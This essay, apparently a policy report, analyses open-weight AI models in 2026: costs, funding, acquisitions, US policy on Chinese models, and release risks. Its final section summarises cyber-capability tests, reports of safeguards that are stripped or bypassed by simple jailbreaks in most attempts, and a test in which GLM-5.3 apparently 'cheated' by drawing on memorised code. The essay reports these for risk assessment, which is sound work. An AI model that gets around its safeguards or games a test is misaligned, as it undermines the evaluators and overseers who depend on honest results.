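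Mozilla also found that 51% of developers who use open models run them in production, meaning in a product or service that people rely on, compared with 63% for closed models. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that the figures come from a survey it ran with Mozilla in May 2026 of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Half of them used both kinds of model. Shrivastava describes the result as the rate at which organisations succeed in deploying models, but the survey counted developers rather than deployment projects. A developer who tries an open model out of curiosity therefore lowers the rate for open models, even if they never meant to deploy it.

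Among professional developers, the rates at small companies are almost equal, 53% for open models and 54% for closed ones, but at companies with more than 1,000 employees they are 57% and 73%. SlashData concludes that large companies can't overcome the difficulties of open models by spending more, since they have plenty of money and still do little better than small ones. Large companies may also have existing contracts with closed suppliers and no reason to try. When Mozilla asked users of open models about their difficulties, the most common answer was the cost of infrastructure or computing, named by 27%, while only 17% said the models weren't good enough. This casts some doubt on the claim that open models cost less, at least for people who run the models themselves.

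### When running a model oneself saves money

A company that wants to run an open model can usually also buy it from a host, so the host's price is the one to beat. The break-even point is:

tokens per month (in millions) = monthly cost of the machines ÷ price per million tokens

Hyperstack charges $64 an hour for 32 GPUs that can run Kimi K3, or $46,720 for a 730-hour month. Brooks Review's figures, which assume three input tokens for each output token, give an average API price of about $5.70 per million tokens. At that price, the monthly rent would buy about 8.2 billion tokens through the API. To process that many in a month, the rented GPUs would have to handle about 3,120 tokens per second around the clock.

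The result is sensitive to every part of the sum:

| Case | Monthly cost | API price per million tokens | Break-even, tokens per month | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs, no staff | $46,720 | $5.70 | 8.2 billion | 3,120 |
| GPUs 40% cheaper | $28,032 | $5.70 | 4.9 billion | 1,870 |
| Two engineers added | $76,720 | $5.70 | 13.5 billion | 5,120 |
| A host at half the price | $46,720 | $2.85 | 16.4 billion | 6,240 |
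| Two engineers and the cheaper host | $76,720 | $2.85 | 26.9 billion | 10,240 |
| Compared with Claude Opus 5 | $46,720 | $10.20 | 4.6 billion | 1,750 |

The engineers' pay of $15,000 a month each and the host that charges half price are assumptions. Shrivastava says the 40% discount on GPUs is roughly what India's government offers through its national AI programme. The comparison with Opus 5 is slightly too favourable to Kimi K3, which needs about 30% more output tokens for the same task.

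Idle time doesn't change the number of tokens needed, but it means the machines must process them in fewer hours. If all the work arrives within eight hours of the day, the machines in the simplest case have to handle about 9,360 tokens a second during those hours, and may not be fast enough. A company avoids this problem if it can return rented GPUs every evening, but not if it has bought them. Hosts serve many customers with different busy hours, so their machines are idle less. They may also charge much less for text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as a long set of instructions, which raises the break-even point further.

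Beating the price of a cheaper model with a rented GPU is even harder. One GPU at Hyperstack's rate of $2 an hour costs $1,460 a month, which would have bought about 8.3 billion tokens from DeepSeek V4 Flash at the August price in the table. To break even, that GPU would have to process almost 3,200 tokens a second continuously.

Only a company with a lot of steady work is likely to save money by running open models itself. Most smaller users can get low costs by using a hosting company, but full local control requires owning or renting the machines. A company will therefore often have to choose between control and lower costs, though Steen-James lists them together.

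### Who pays for training

The main economic objection to relying on open models is that if hosts compete the price down to the cost of computing, nothing is left for the developer that trained the model. The developer spends heavily on training before the first sale, and a host that copies the weights doesn't have to recover that cost. Nagle and Yue estimate that in one week of September 2025, DeepSeek's models earned $76,000 on OpenRouter, more than any other open developer's, while Anthropic's earned $2.7 million. Low prices help buyers now, but a developer that can't pay for training may never release its next model.

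One reply is that companies can profit from a free model by selling what people need to run it. This works best for NVIDIA, which had 90% of the GPU market in 2023, according to an estimate cited by the OECD. NVIDIA therefore benefits from nearly any growth in AI use, whoever hosts the models. It can gain even if total spending stays flat, because when a customer moves from a closed model to an open one, part of the bill shifts from the developer's margin to computing.

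The reply is less convincing for cloud companies. If Amazon trains an open model, Microsoft and Google can host it too, so Amazon gains only from customers who choose its own cloud. Amazon also earns money from closed models. Demirer and colleagues note that it has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which uses Amazon's chips and data centres for training. An open model good enough to replace Claude would make that investment less valuable. Amazon therefore has a reason to publish useful open models, but also a reason not to make them as good as the best models.

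Tom's Hardware reports that token use grew more than 25-fold in a year as prices fell. People also had better models and new kinds of agents to use, so price may not have been the main cause. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a host cuts its price for a model by 1%, its sales of that model rise by only slightly more than 1%, and some of that increase comes from rival hosts. They doubt that lower prices alone raise total spending in the short run.

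A developer of open models can also earn substantial revenue by running the fastest version itself, keeping its largest model closed (as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max), or charging the bigger hosts a fee (as Moonshot's licence allows). Each method withholds something from competitors. The more a developer earns from exclusive rights, the less its customers gain from competition between hosts. Moonshot may have found a workable compromise with Kimi K3, which still costs less per token than its closed rivals, but hardly less per task.

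Public money avoids this conflict, because a government doesn't need to recover the cost from users. For example, a consortium trained the Swiss national model on public supercomputers. Public projects can pay for good models of moderate size, which would be enough for a lot of ordinary work, but they are unlikely to keep up with the frontier on their own because of the scale of private spending. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on data centres and other capital in 2025, according to the OECD, and analysts expected them to spend $660 billion in 2026.

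The objection shows that the supply of open models depends on a few sponsors that have reasons other than revenue to fund them and can stop when those reasons change. It doesn't show that the supply will end, since companies have kept publishing open models despite the poor revenue.

### Whether open weights spread power or move it

Competition among model developers has increased. The OECD counted nine developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks in January 2024, and 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight over roughly three years. The OECD thinks open source has helped by lowering the cost of entry and putting pressure on prices. It also warns that shared standards can tie customers to the company at the centre of them, and that the supply of chips and cloud computing remains concentrated. Three companies had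 74% of the world's cloud market in 2023. Open weights don't directly reduce this concentration, and having more companies host the models adds customers for the same chips.

Two large acquisitions in the summer of 2026 made the question more pressing, since both concerned companies that connect users with open models.

The payments company Stripe confirmed on 19 August that it was buying OpenRouter but didn't disclose the price. Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) had put it at more than $7 billion, compared with OpenRouter's valuation of $1.3 billion a few months earlier. The Indian Express' *Stripe to buy OpenRouter* cites a report of over $7.5 billion, and IlSoftware.it's *Perché Stripe compra OpenRouter* (2026) cites others of more than $8 billion. When the companies announced the deal, OpenRouter expected it to take a few more weeks to close.

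OpenRouter adds a fee of about 5.5% to what its customers spend, whichever model they use. Stanciuc (2026), in *Stripe reportedly acquires OpenRouter, the AI model router, for over $7bn*, reads the purchase as a bet that the lasting profits in AI will come from metering and billing. By default, OpenRouter favours cheaper hosts when it distributes requests for an open model. Stripe will control that setting, and could weaken price competition between hosts by changing it. Alex Atallah, OpenRouter's chief executive, said developers need a neutral layer between them and the models. If OpenRouter stops being neutral, developers can buy from the hosts directly, but they would have to compare prices and handle failures themselves.

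NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face is larger. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced the agreed price of $12,930,300,000 on 3 September. More than 18 million people use Hugging Face, which holds over three million models. Huang promised that it would stay open to every model builder, cloud and type of chip, and that nobody would need NVIDIA's hardware to use it. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, noted that the deal still had to clear regulators. He added that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA the year before and called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. This time Delangue approached NVIDIA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*.

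NVIDIA has a good reason to keep its promise, because a site that drove away developers would do less to increase demand for chips. It could still favour its own products in smaller ways, such as by making them the default or supporting them better. Users have some protection because most open licences let anyone copy the models to another site. But moving 18 million people would be much harder than moving the files, and a new site would lack the discussions, tests and tools that make Hugging Face useful.

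Power may also move to the software around the model, as Krikorian expects. Shrivastava describes a supporting case from Mozilla's report. A laboratory's model scored almost 22 percentage points higher on a coding test with an independent developer's software than with the laboratory's own. Within two months, the laboratory had adapted its software to its newest model and overtaken the best independent alternative. Independent developers can do similar work for open models, but a company that builds the model and software together has an advantage.

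A more basic criticism is that the whole debate fails to question corporate power. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) compares July's open-weights letter with *Pacing the Frontier*, in which employees of AI companies asked for help in slowing the most advanced work. He argues that both lead to the same two-tier arrangement, in which open models spread AI through the economy and public life while a small circle of companies keeps building the strongest systems and helps write the rules for them. More than 270 companies and organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, had signed the open-weights letter by 3 August.

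Scott is right that these companies have little to fear from the kind of openness they support. NVIDIA sells the chips and Microsoft rents out the computers, and neither has offered to open up that part of its business. But he gives too little weight to what customers gain. A company that uses GLM-5.2 can change hosts when the price rises, or run the model itself, without asking Z.ai or anyone else, though it has a much harder time avoiding NVIDIA.

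## What the calls for open models ask government and industry to do

People had been asking for more American open models for at least a year before OSI and OFAI published their statement. Many others joined the call in July 2026 because officials in Washington were discussing whether to cut American companies off from Chinese models. Some of the requests would cost the government nothing, and others would take hundreds of millions of dollars.

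### The threat of a ban

On 20 July, the week after Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the model's success had revived plans to restrict Chinese AI. According to unnamed sources, officials had earlier considered four measures:

- adding several Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist;
- publishing a security advisory that would discourage companies from using Chinese models;
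- letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach;
- using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

Colleagues who favoured light regulation stopped all four, but some of those colleagues had since left the government. This time the debate reached the White House chief of staff and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report in which five people said the options included sanctions, the blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

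The Entity List mainly controls what Americans may supply to a listed company, so it is uncertain how it would apply to weights that anyone can download. One of Axios's sources, however, expected that Americans without a licence would lose access. A ban on cloud companies' dealings with Chinese developers would probably have affected Kimi K3 most, because its licence, unlike GLM-5.2's, requires large hosts to make an agreement with the developer.

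David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that closed developers would benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. But the opponents of a ban had money at stake too. According to The Decoder, executives at NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised the resistance because they feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would lock in their lead. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power, with the security argument added on.

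After the companies objected, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported on 5 August that a new voluntary review of advanced models would exempt open ones. This did not settle what to do about Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the scheme was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, since it depends on developers' cooperation.

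By mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Officials have also discussed a milder measure, under which companies might have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent and says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, but under the plan it would still have to name them. The rule would make Chinese models embarrassing to use rather than illegal, giving American models an advantage unrelated to quality or price. Reuters could not tell whether the idea had much support inside the government.

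### The industry letter

The companies opposing restrictions published their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July. They compared the choice facing the United States with the one in the 1980s, when open source pioneers challenged the belief that companies had to keep tight control of their code. Like OSI, they made points about competition and control. They also argued that open weights let an organisation use small, specialised models for routine work and pay frontier prices only for the hardest problems.

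The signatories asked policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also wanted the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying of closed models. Avoiding restrictions would cost the government nothing and would protect many of the signatories' businesses at once. The signatories named no sum for the computing and the datasets and did not offer to pay for them.

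Twenty-five organisations signed at the launch. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) noted that the three leading developers of closed models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were missing. OpenAI had signed by the next day, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta warning about dangers*. By 3 August, the list published with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* had more than 270 names, including Google and Amazon. Anthropic was not listed, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that the company also opposed a blanket ban.

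OpenAI signed the letter, although it reportedly wanted restrictions on Chinese rivals. The letter does not mention China, so a company could sign it and still favour action against Moonshot or DeepSeek. OpenAI told the New York Times that the progress of Chinese models was a reason for a national framework, not a case against openness.

Signing didn't oblige anyone to publish a model either. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, as Meta did at the time with Muse Spark. Many other signatories are hosts, chip makers, cloud companies or businesses that use AI, such as Uber and Spotify. They would all gain if somebody else paid to train good models and gave them away.

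OSI, OFAI and Ai2 were not on the list on 3 August, but all five companies that sponsor OSI's fellowship were. OSI may have stayed off because the letter concerns open weights, which it considers good but insufficient. Its September statement supports much the same cause as the letter without endorsing the text.

### Who would pay and who would build

Five other proposals are more specific about who should do what. The earliest came in May 2025, when the Open Forum for Artificial Intelligence (2025) sent comments on research strategy to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office. The ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project followed in August with Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, by Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sets out a programme of government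 purchasing and funding. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered the industry letter in *Public Intelligence*, on his blog arg min. Most recently, the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposed a bargain with the closed laboratories.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who builds | What they release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Forum for Artificial Intelligence | The federal government | Universities and other developers of Open Source AI | Datasets, and systems that meet OSI's definition |
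| Interconnects | Companies, charities and government agencies | At least one American laboratory with 10,000 or more GPUs | A family of models, ideally with data, code and checkpoints |
| Ramaswamy and Perault | The government, as customer and research funder | Companies, researchers and agencies | Publicly funded tools, data and code |
| arg min | A consortium of technology companies | Open source developers | Weights, code and training text |
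| Manhattan Institute | Closed laboratories, through any sales they lose | The same laboratories | Open-weight versions of their models, on a schedule |

The ATOM Project wants funding to be concentrated. In 2025, its supporters estimated that building a leading open model takes a cluster of 10,000 or more top GPUs and a team of between fifty and a few hundred people. They argued that the same investment would not produce one if it were spread over many small projects. They wanted models of 200 to 600 billion parameters or more, with smaller versions for phones and laptops, and hoped for results within 6 to 12 months.

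American companies have since done part of this without a national project. NVIDIA, Reflection, Thinking Machines Lab and Amazon have published models of about 500 billion parameters or more. The project's supporters also wanted training data, code and checkpoints to be published, which is still much rarer. Chinese models have also become larger, with Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, so a laboratory built to the 2025 specification might produce a very good model that was still well behind the best Chinese one.

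OFAI favours a more dispersed effort. It asked for long-term funding for a network of universities, flexible enough for researchers to use a new discovery without waiting months or years for the next round of grants. It also wanted Open Source AI for healthcare, education, agriculture and research, and cited OLMo as an example. These measures would help if the United States has too few open models that scientists can study. They would do much less for a company choosing between Kimi K3 and an American rival, and if the ATOM Project is right about concentration, a network of universities would never train a model of that size.

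The strongest part of OFAI's submission concerns data. A company has little reason to pay for a dataset that its competitors can use for free, so OFAI wants the government to pay. It names three projects that could use the money:

- the Public Interest Corpus, which prepares training data from libraries, archives and museums;
- the Institutional Data Initiative, which turns the collections of universities, libraries and government agencies into open datasets;
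- the US Repository Network, which aims to connect existing collections of research.

The submission also restates OSI's definition of Open Source AI, but OFAI asks for "preferably the original data", with a detailed description only where the law prevents release. OSI's published definition requires only the description. A funding agency would therefore get greater openness by following OFAI's wording than by following OSI's.

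OFAI is more specific on all this than the companies behind the July letter, which ask for shared datasets without naming any and for open models without saying how open they should be. OFAI also wants grants for research into how much openness an outside evaluator needs, and wants the standards agency NIST to help experts agree on methods. The companies are clearer that the government should not interfere with open releases or ordinary distillation. In the September passage that Steen-James quotes, OFAI's members ask for investment and collaboration but no longer mention the named projects, the university network or the definition. They gave no budget, model size or number of GPUs either time.

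Recht wants to go further than OFAI and publish the training text. He thinks the American technology industry has enough people and money to build such a model, and that each member of a consortium would contribute only a tiny share of its wealth. But a company that stayed out could still download the finished model, so each has a reason to let the others pay. NVIDIA might join anyway because it sells chips.

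Recht considers copyright the hard part. Developers of closed models say that training on copyrighted books and websites is fair use, which American law allows without permission. Recht replies that open developers should then have access to the same material. However, a court could allow a company to train on a novel and still forbid it to distribute copies. An open corpus would probably need new law or the consent of many rights holders, and Recht expects a long argument over what society owes the people who wrote the texts. OFAI's library projects avoid some of this conflict, but they could take years and might leave open developers with less recent text than closed developers have.

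Ramaswamy and Perault rely more on the government's ordinary powers. They want agencies to consider open tools on equal terms when buying software, and to publish what they build. They would require recipients of research grants to release any data and results that aren't sensitive. They propose a new institute inside NIST to offer startups and researchers affordable computing and datasets. To protect developers, they oppose bans, as well as rules that an open developer can't obey, such as a duty to revoke an irrevocable licence. They want the law to hold the people who misuse a model responsible, rather than its developer.

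These recommendations repeat OSI's advice on purchasing, which is more practical than anything in its September post. OSI tells agencies not to specify a particular company's product, to count the cost of support and of moving data later as well as the initial price, and to require open interfaces so they can change suppliers.

However, purchasing may do little to finance new models if agencies buy from hosts that pay the developer nothing. A grant would reach the developer directly, but Ramaswamy and Perault's example is small. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has spent €24.6 million on more than 60 open source projects, or about €400,000 each. That can pay to maintain a piece of software, but not to train a large model. Andreessen Horowitz also invests in startups that would benefit from cheap computing and limited liability, so it has a financial interest in the whole programme.

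The Manhattan Institute's plan would use models that the closed laboratories have already trained. The laboratories want a safe harbour from antitrust law, which would guarantee that regulators won't treat their cooperation on security as collusion. Just Security explains that company lawyers often won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms because the law is unclear. Under the plan, any laboratory that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks.

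This would answer developers' complaint that American releases are too irregular to plan around, at almost no cost to taxpayers. But the laboratories might not accept. A laboratory would compare the value of the legal protection with the sales it expected to lose to hosts, and it could decline. It might also get the legal clarity it needs without agreeing to anything in return. Just Security quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI that treats official guidance as an alternative to a safe harbour. If the Justice Department published clear guidance, the government would have little left to offer the laboratories.

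The Manhattan Institute admits that the released models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property, and that few models may meet all three conditions. A release schedule would also have to cover the licence, because a laboratory could keep to the schedule and still publish on terms that drove businesses away. The institute reports that 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters carry an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones.

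### What one model would cost

The ATOM Project's figures allow a rough budget for a laboratory that trains one leading open model. Renting the computers costs:

monthly rent = number of GPUs × price per GPU-hour × 730 hours

Hyperstack charges $2 an hour for an older data-centre GPU, so renting 10,000 of them costs $14.6 million a month. The table shows three cases.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
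| GPUs | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $2 | $2 | $4 |
| Months | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Computing | $87.6 million | $175.2 million | $350.4 million |
| Staff | 50 | 150 | 300 |
| Cost per person per month | $15,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Total staff cost | $4.5 million | $54 million | $180 million |
| Data | $0 | $20 million | $100 million |
| Total | $92 million | $249 million | $630 million |

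The number of GPUs, the 6 to 12 months and the staffing range come from the ATOM Project. The higher rental price, staff pay and the cost of data are assumptions. The cost of data is the least certain, because a developer can collect public web pages for almost nothing, while licences for recent books and news could cost far more than $100 million. A customer that rented 10,000 GPUs for a year should get a discount, but newer chips cost more to rent.

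Recht's estimate is much lower. He writes that DeepSeek and Moonshot arguably trained their models for under $10 million, which would rent 10,000 GPUs for only three weeks. The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different costs. The ATOM Project calls the often quoted $5 million for DeepSeek V3 misleading because it covers the final training run and leaves out most of the work before it.

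A common rule of thumb gives the size of that final run:

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. Assuming Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the run needed about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. At 400 trillion operations a second per GPU, a realistic speed for the H100 chips in the ATOM Project's estimate, that would take 13 million GPU-hours and cost $26 million at $2 an hour. With 10,000 GPUs, it would take 54 days. So the final run of a model like Kimi K3 might account for about a seventh of the computing in the middle case. The rest would go to experiments, failed runs, later training and the smaller models in the family.

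Even the high estimate is less than a tenth of 1% of the $660 billion that analysts expected the five largest American technology companies to invest in 2026. If the 270 signatories of the July letter shared the middle budget equally, each would pay about $920,000. Recht is therefore right that a consortium could afford it, even if his cost estimate is too low. But the best models improve so quickly that the laboratory would need a similar sum again within a year or so to stay competitive.

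### What the federal government has done

The Trump administration has supported open models in principle since July 2025, when it devoted a section of its AI Action Plan to encouraging them. Its later documents are less consistent. In August 2026 the White House science office published a national security strategy for technology that named 15 critical areas, including AI, which it divided into 12 subfields. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the 24-page document never mentions open weights. The omission may not mean much, because the office described its lists as incomplete and still had to publish a separate plan for AI.

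In the largest relevant grant, NSF committed $75 million to Ai2 to build a fully open family of models for science, and NVIDIA added $77 million. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the first computers, which use NVIDIA chips, began operating in May 2026. The grant is close to what OFAI requested, because it gives public money to a developer that publishes its data and code as well as its weights. The full $152 million would rent the ATOM Project's 10,000 GPUs for a little over ten months, with nothing left for staff. It can pay for useful scientific models, but probably not for a series of frontier models.

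NSF also runs the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers, data and models supplied by government and companies. NSF says NAIRR's pilot has supported more than 800 projects since 2024. In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center received $35 million over five years to set up and run a permanent operations centre (Bruch, 2026). NAIRR gives many researchers a modest amount of computing each, which suits people who want to study or fine-tune a model. The ATOM Project considers NAIRR valuable but says it can't produce a breakthrough model, because that takes a great deal of computing for one team at once.

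Congress has shown more interest in NAIRR than in paying for open models. The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law, and the House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June 2026. AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a Senate version, introduced in April with cosponsors from both parties.

A second bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, deals with open models directly. Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, introduced it on 27 August, and a House subcommittee passed it five days later. The bill would require the Commerce Department to identify what stops people from adopting American open models, work with companies to remove those barriers, and assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of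 Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The department would also compare those foreign models with American ones on cost, performance and use, and publish the results.

That comparison would be useful, since most of the present figures come from companies with something to sell. But Evans's office mentions no money for training, so the bill would promote existing models more than create new ones. The bill would also have to deal with models of mixed origin. Evans would count a model as American if US persons developed it and made it available, but the Manhattan Institute notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 build on Chinese models.

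In August, Senator Jim Banks, another Republican, asked the administration for something closer to what OSI and OFAI want. GigaLaw's *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'* reports that he called for incentives for American companies to develop open-weight models and wanted to make it harder for Chinese developers to use American chips. Incentives are more likely than a legal duty to publish weights. The vice president praised cooperation over regulation when the White House announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies on 29 September, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

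The administration can raise large amounts of computing. On 8 October it announced $2.4 billion in pledges from technology companies for its Genesis Mission, which promotes the use of AI in science. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* lists $1 billion from NVIDIA, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. The total is nearly ten times the middle budget for an open model. However, the companies promised AI tools and computing credits for research and for more than 15 federal agencies, and it was unclear how they would set the capacity aside. NVIDIA, AMD, OpenAI and Google had signed the July letter asking policymakers to give researchers more computing. Their pledges could meet part of that request without adding any open models.

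## The risks of releasing model weights and the replies

Money and computing can produce a very capable open model, but its developer still has to decide whether publishing the weights is safe. The main objection to publishing them has four steps:

1. Nobody can recall the weights. Once people have copied the files, the developer can neither delete those copies nor replace them with a corrected version.
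2. Users can remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and developers of closed models also filter requests and answers on their own servers. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and train it to stop refusing.
3. The developer cannot see misuse. A company that runs a closed model can look for suspicious requests and close the accounts that send them, but it has no view of a model on somebody else's computer.
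4. The possible harm grows with capability. A model that writes bad code is of little use to a criminal even without safeguards. One that can break into a company's network by itself is a different matter.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, made the first three points in July 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it wrote that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also acknowledged the benefits, including safety research that needs the weights, some of which AISI does itself.

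The first three steps apply to every open-weight model, even one too weak to cause harm. So the objection depends on the fourth step and on how much harm people could do without the new model.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what would happen anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

The second term covers the harm people do with closed models, with open models that are already public, and with older sources such as textbooks, search engines and hired experts. If a fraudster uses a new open model to write an email that last year's model would have written just as well, the release has added no harm. The harm that a release prevents also counts, so the marginal risk can be negative if defenders use the model to repair enough software.

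A model can add some risk without being more capable than its predecessors, for instance by running on cheaper machines. The baseline for comparison also shifts, because it includes each earlier release. Ten releases, each slightly stronger than the last, could look harmless one at a time but add up to a large change, so a regulator that compared each model only with the one before might never find a reason to object.

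### How far open models trail in cyber capability

A model's skill at cyberattacks is easier to measure than its skill at biological ones, because a tester can build a network and let the model attack it. AISI used two kinds of test for its July estimate. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. A data analyst could do the easiest tasks, while the eight hardest required at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

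The second test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model usually had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI concluded from these results that the best open models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

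That estimate depends mainly on GLM-5.2. In the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model even at its release, so DeepSeek's lag there was longer than the estimate. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them. AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jump in capability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April.

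Price matters to an attacker as well. A full run in the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the same attack on average, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the full attack once in ten attempts, and the two most capable closed models did so six and seven times. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

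Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was stronger again. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could build complete attacks on software flaws without human help. Anthropic had first announced that ability in Mythos Preview, about five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. All of the paper's results come from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other sources broadly support them. Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, given in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, falls at the upper end of AISI's range. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the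 best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

Some tests may overstate how well a model would find flaws in private software that wasn't in its training data. When Irregular planted flaws in open source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model drew on code memorized from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, so it affects the absolute scores more than the gap between open and closed models.

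### The attacks of autumn 2026

The best evidence that criminals use open models against real networks comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which on 24 November reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers used agent software that security professionals had designed to test their clients' defences (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC said attacks had become cheaper largely because this software was widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

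It is hard to say how much of the rise is due to open models, because illegal resellers also sell access to hosted models. Attackers who couldn't download weights would still have had that option, though it would perhaps have been more expensive and less reliable. The NCSC did not say what share of attacks used open models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a count by the firm Infrawatch of 8,105 machines running such agent software, but the count doesn't show which models they used.

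The NCSC also said that the attackers did not exploit any new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It described the attacks as noisy and easy to detect, at least for now. This is evidence that open models already make ordinary crime faster and cheaper, but not that they have enabled attacks that a skilled person could not carry out before.

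### Matching the Chinese models, or passing them

Suppose an American company publishes the weights of a model about as strong as the best Chinese ones, a case close to that of Amazon's Ergo. If the company had withheld the weights, a criminal could have downloaded GLM-5.3, whose safeguards hardly work. Withholding the American model would have protected very few people, and legitimate users would have lost a supplier.

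Released weights can't be recalled, which strengthens the case for release here. Even if Z.ai stopped publishing models tomorrow, copies of GLM-5.3 would remain in circulation, so the baseline for judging new releases will not fall. However, two models with similar overall scores could still differ in one dangerous subject. An American model that was no better than Kimi K3 at coding but much better at virology would add a risk that its overall score would not reflect. A developer therefore needs to test the dangerous subjects separately instead of relying on a leaderboard.

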